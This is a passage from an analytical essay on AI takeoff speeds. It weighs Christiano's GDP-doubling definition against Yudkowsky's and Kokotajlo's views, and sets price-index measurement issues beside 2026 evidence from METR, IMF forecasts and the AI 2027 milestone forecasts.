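Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave another reason to doubt that the economy would pass the test. In late 2021, he set out what he thought Yudkowsky would say about a four-year doubling followed by a one-year doubling. It requires a good many things to go a particular way:

- AI capable of producing this growth has to be possible before the world ends.
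- That AI must not lead to superintelligence within four years, and nobody may reach superintelligence by another route in that time.
- Researchers have to choose to develop it, which may involve foresight and risky bets.
- Other people have to use it to pursue a wide variety of large economic gains.
- Regulators have to let them.

Bensinger concluded that Yudkowsky would put the chance far below 30%. A one-word reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, was "Affirmed."

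The list is a useful reminder of how much the test requires, but its length isn't decisive, because the conditions may be linked. Six independent conditions with an 80% chance each would all hold only 26% of the time. If they all depended on the same thing, they might hold together nearly 80% of the time. Christiano's view links several of them. If AI becomes useful gradually and can earn enormous profits, investors and researchers have the same reason to develop it, deploy it and look for countries that will allow it. Bensinger expected this answer and wrote that Yudkowsky would regard such assumptions about how competent the world is, or how smoothly AI will improve, as somewhere between unsupported and contradicted by events so far.

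The condition about superintelligence is harder to dismiss. Profits give companies a reason to deploy weaker AI, but also to build stronger AI as fast as they can, so superintelligence could arrive before a four-year doubling of GDP is complete.

### The odds

The participants put numbers on their views in the discussions of late 2021.

| Forecaster | Slow | Fast | Meaning of "slow" and "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
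| Christiano | about 70% | 30% | Four-year-doubling test |
| Kokotajlo | 30% | 70% | Intuitive sense |
| Kokotajlo | at most 15% | about 85% | Four-year-doubling test |
| Yudkowsky, as one commenter guessed | 5% | 80% | Not specified; 15% for something else |

Kokotajlo gave Bensinger's reasons for the difference between his two estimates. The difference implies at least a 15% chance that takeoff will be slow in the intuitive sense but fast by the GDP-doubling test, so he thinks the choice of definition matters a good deal.

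The 70% for slow takeoff attributed to Christiano is another commenter's summary, and it is probably too high. Christiano gave 30% to a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year one, and 10–20% to the crazier world that Yudkowsky imagines. He said he gave similar odds to other strange outcomes, including no explosive growth at all, and a single power that stops economic growth before output is doubling every four years. Neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling would happen in these two cases, so takeoff would be neither slow nor fast by his definition. If he meant 10–20% for each of these two, only 30–50% remains for a slow takeoff. The single-power case is also fairly close to what worries Kokotajlo, since anyone able to halt the world's growth has probably left others little say over AI.

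Christiano doesn't seem to have given up the definition. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently from about 2023, he agreed that percentage growth rates are a terrible way to discuss growth above 50% a year and said he mildly preferred counting doublings per year. He said he would "probably defend" his "definitional choice for slow takeoff", but left that for another time.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that Christiano's slow takeoff was hard to reconcile with AGI arriving within ten years. If AGI came in 2030 after a slow takeoff, the world economy should be doubling in 2029, should already have doubled between 2025 and 2028, and should probably have been accelerating when he wrote. That did not seem about to happen. Christiano and Cotra mostly concluded that AGI was further away, while Kokotajlo mostly concluded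 that takeoff would be fast. He believed Christiano agreed that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

Davidson's model shows a similar connection. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his median estimate is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ computing operations. If it took about 10³¹, he would put the chance of a takeoff lasting under three years at about 70%, and under one year at about 40%. He is measuring how quickly AI becomes able to do the world's cognitive work, not how quickly output rises.

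Christiano made the same connection in a reply under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. He could easily imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before it became superintelligent, whether he listed possible uses or extended current growth rates for another five to ten years. He thought this was mainly hard to picture for people who could not imagine transformative AI arriving in the 2030s rather than the 2020s. He thought it was most likely to arrive in the 2030s.

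## Would an AI takeoff show up in GDP, and what do the figures show so far?

Growth figures can help settle the argument only if AI's effects show up in them in time. New technologies often take a while to raise productivity. Statisticians also have to combine the prices of many goods into one number, which can hide large changes in some of them.

Matthew Barnett, the commenter who cited Aghion and Howitt's textbook, wrote that technological revolutions generally come before the productivity growth they cause. Adoption could even slow measured growth at first. Suppose companies that produce a fifth of world output each move 5% of their work from making things to redesigning how they make them. If statisticians don't count the redesign as output, measured world output is 1% lower than it would have been, and growth of 3% becomes about 2% that year. The redesign might later make those companies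 30% more productive, which would raise world output by 6%.

### How a price index treats cheap goods

Statisticians measure real output by dividing total spending by a price index. The simplest index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Suppose AI makes the goods that account for half of spending ten times cheaper, and other prices stay the same. The basket now costs 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its old price, so the same total spending buys 1.82 times as much. If AI makes those goods 10,000 times cheaper, measured output rises to 2.00 times its old level. A commenter on Christiano's definition worried about cases like this, in which a thousandfold difference in what AI has achieved changes measured output by only a tenth.

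With a fixed basket, if AI leaves half of spending unchanged, measured output can't more than double, however cheap the other half becomes. A slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling followed by a one-year doubling, so AI would have to transform more than three-quarters of spending to produce both by cutting prices.

Official statistics don't usually use fixed prices. In 1996 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis replaced them with chaining, which updates the weights as spending changes, so each good's growth counts in proportion to its current share of spending. If people keep spending half their money on the goods that AI makes cheaper, the ceiling disappears.

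| Rise in measured output | Half of goods 10 times cheaper | Half of goods 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed basket | 1.82 times | 2.00 times |
| Chained weights, spending still split equally | 3.16 times | 100 times |

Much therefore depends on how people spend the money they save on cheaper goods. If they soon have enough of those goods and spend the rest on housing, the cheap goods lose weight in GDP, and further growth in their output adds little to it. John Wentworth, a LessWrong writer, thinks this usually happens. He argues that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised, so its smooth history is almost no evidence that AI will progress smoothly. In his view, even after a massive jump in AI, something would stay expensive and dominate GDP, even if it were only old master paintings.

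This is a good reason not to infer smooth AI progress from smooth GDP, but it doesn't make a takeoff invisible. The index can't distinguish a large change from an enormous one, but it still registers a large one. Output measured with the fixed basket rises by 82% when half of all goods become ten times cheaper, which would be obvious if it happened within a year.

New goods can distort the figures more seriously. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet. The supply of quartets grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and now have music too. But as they spend a larger share of their money on quartets, measured growth falls towards 1%. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks self-replicating,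 general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. He treats the most extreme case, in which full automation lowers measured growth, as a theoretical curiosity. He considers a milder case, in which measured growth doesn't rise very much, unlikely but not crazy.

Even with perfect statistics, output might respond slowly to AI. In the standard models reviewed in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), fully automating production raises growth dramatically, but automating research alone may not. Jones and Tonetti find that growth accelerates on the way to full automation, but remarkably slowly. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks still left to people limit output even when machines do most of the others. If that is right, growth might rise gradually enough to meet Christiano's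 definition of a slow takeoff, but long after AI could do most kinds of work.

### Growth of 3% and AI that doubles in months

The world economy is growing at its usual pace. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1% for the year, after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It expects 3.4% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). World output would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years.

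AI already has some effect on these figures. The IMF says the AI boom is offsetting damage from the war in the Middle East, which has closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil much more expensive. But much of that boom is investment in chips and other equipment. GDP counts the equipment as output when companies produce it, whether or not the AI that runs on it ever makes anyone more productive.

Measures of AI itself are changing much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing roughly eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model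 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update with much longer tasks, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but are getting harder to measure.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimates for individual models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis that allowed for uncertainty in how long people take. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

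METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast Anthropic's models are improving now with how fast they improved between March 2024 and October 2025. The models are now improving about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this implies that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

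Something close to the first doubling of research speed that Christiano imagined in 2021 has now happened at one leading company, while world economic growth is still about 3%. Research has therefore accelerated before the economy, as Kokotajlo's argument requires, but this doesn't show that a point of no return will also come before growth accelerates.

Other evidence suggests that AI is less useful in practice than its time horizons imply. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

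The internal figures are probably a better guide to GDP, because companies pay for useful work in messy conditions. They are also evidence against AI being close to doing research alone. But AI can speed up research without working alone for long periods, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it already does.

### Two forecasts from 2021

Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that AGI in 2030 after a slow takeoff would require output to double over 2025–2028. By the IMF's figures, output will have grown by only 6.7% in the first two of those four years. To double by the end of 2028, it would have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If 2027 goes as the IMF expects, output would have to grow by 81% in 2028.

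That path is almost ruled out. Even if growth jumped to 19% in January 2027 and stayed there, output would not double until the end of 2030. But Kokotajlo's claim was conditional, so the growth figures don't show that takeoff will be fast. AGI could instead come later, as Christiano and Cotra mostly concluded. The figures on AI progress make that conclusion harder to defend than it was in 2021.

Kokotajlo repeated the argument in a later discussion of OpenAI's o3 model. Someone had quoted Christiano's definition of slow takeoff and said the world was in the early stages of one. Kokotajlo replied that takeoff would be fast by that definition, and that recent progress made this more likely because it shortened timelines. For takeoff to be slow, companies would have to use AI short of superintelligence widely enough, and for long enough, to double the economy. If superintelligence is only a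 few years away, there isn't much time for that.

The argument also assumes that once superintelligence exists, output will double in a year or less. But factories, energy supplies and the remaining human tasks could limit growth, so that output first takes four years to double. Takeoff would then count as slow by Christiano's test, even though superintelligence came before that doubling. Short timelines therefore point to a fast takeoff only if superintelligence overcomes these bottlenecks quickly.

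Christiano's forecast that spending on AI research and development would rise from about $10 billion a year towards trillions looks better. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that a single coding tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early 2026. The IMF estimates that the closure of the strait reduced world growth by about 0.3 percentage points. If the wider AI boom made up for just that loss, it added roughly $300 billion to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

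Neither figure measures research spending, so they can't confirm the forecast directly, but both are consistent with an industry that has grown enormously since 2021. That growth isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky, who also thought companies might spend a trillion dollars on AI before the end. Christiano could also be right about investment without unusual GDP growth. If AI spending rose from nothing to $1 trillion a year over five years, and all of it were extra output, it would add only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

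### What normal growth leaves open

Normal economic growth alongside rapid AI progress has two obvious explanations. AI may already be able to raise growth a great deal, but companies may need years to reorganise around it, which would mean that *L*₁ in the earlier model is long. Or AI may not yet be able to raise growth much, because it does well-specified tasks well and messy ones badly, in which case *C*₁ has not arrived.

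Annual growth of 3.1% is consistent with either a long lag before AI's effects appear in GDP or a modest effect from present AI. If the lag is long, growth could rise sharply with no further advance in AI. If the present effect is modest, faster growth would require better AI, which might also be capable of causing a point of no return. Both explanations could be partly right, since AI may be ready to transform software but not construction.

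The record can't confirm Kokotajlo's order of events either. Growth has not accelerated, but nobody has observed an AI-driven point of no return. He allows that people might lose their influence gradually, so the fact that nobody has observed this loss is weak evidence that it has not begun. Christiano's proposed bet on a year of 10% growth also remains open.

### Measuring capabilities and impact separately

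Tom Davidson distinguishes two kinds of takeoff. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds*, define capabilities takeoff by how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, and impact takeoff by how quickly its effect on the world increases. Christiano's test measures impact takeoff. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered measuring takeoff by the time between 5% and 30% annual growth. This would be easy to observe, but he noted that bottlenecks could delay or limit the effect on GDP while capabilities grew explosively. He instead chose the time between when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it can automate 100%.

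His model still produces growth figures. The slides give these median doubling times for world output in the years before AI can readily automate every task:

| Years before full automation | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years |

Interpolating between these figures suggests that output multiplies by about 1.8 or 1.9 in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Takeoff therefore narrowly counts as fast by Christiano's test, much as it does in his simple model when AI output triples each year. The result is rough because each figure is a median across many simulations, so together they don't describe a single path.

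The model also assumes that companies deploy AI as soon as it exists. A constant delay would postpone all the growth without changing the result of the test. If better AI shortened the delay, however, the effects of several generations of AI would arrive close together, and growth would jump more abruptly. Impact takeoff could then look fast even if capabilities improved steadily.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that METR's assessment of Anthropic moved him strongly towards expecting AI to fully automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion in capabilities afterwards. Extra AI labour had roughly doubled the speed of progress before a shortage of computing power got in the way, which ruled out the strongest bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Jones and Tonetti describe bottlenecks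 in the whole economy, where AI has to work alongside many more kinds of human labour. If bottlenecks are weaker inside AI companies than outside, capabilities takeoff could run far ahead of impact takeoff.

### "AI 2027" and its milestones

Kokotajlo and colleagues now forecast AI progress mainly through milestones in AI research. Their scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, has AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Two milestones in their later forecasts depend on what a leading AI company would choose to do:

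- With an Automated Coder, the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

Both can occur before AI affects world output, so slow deployment in the wider economy doesn't delay them. They are harder to observe, though, because no company is likely to face such a choice in its pure form.

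In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At the 65% rate, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

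Neither definition involves world GDP. A Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 while the world economy grew by the 3.4% that the IMF expects, especially if the company used it mostly to build better AI. The IMF's forecast doesn't rule out the automation of AI research. However, the IMF does assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, which would be surprising in the year that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe.

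In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still consider using one economic measure, AI companies' revenue, to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, although they prefer to measure how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. Revenue responds sooner than world output does because it rises as soon as customers pay. But it measures what customers will pay for the AI they can buy, and a company may already be using better AI to develop its next model.
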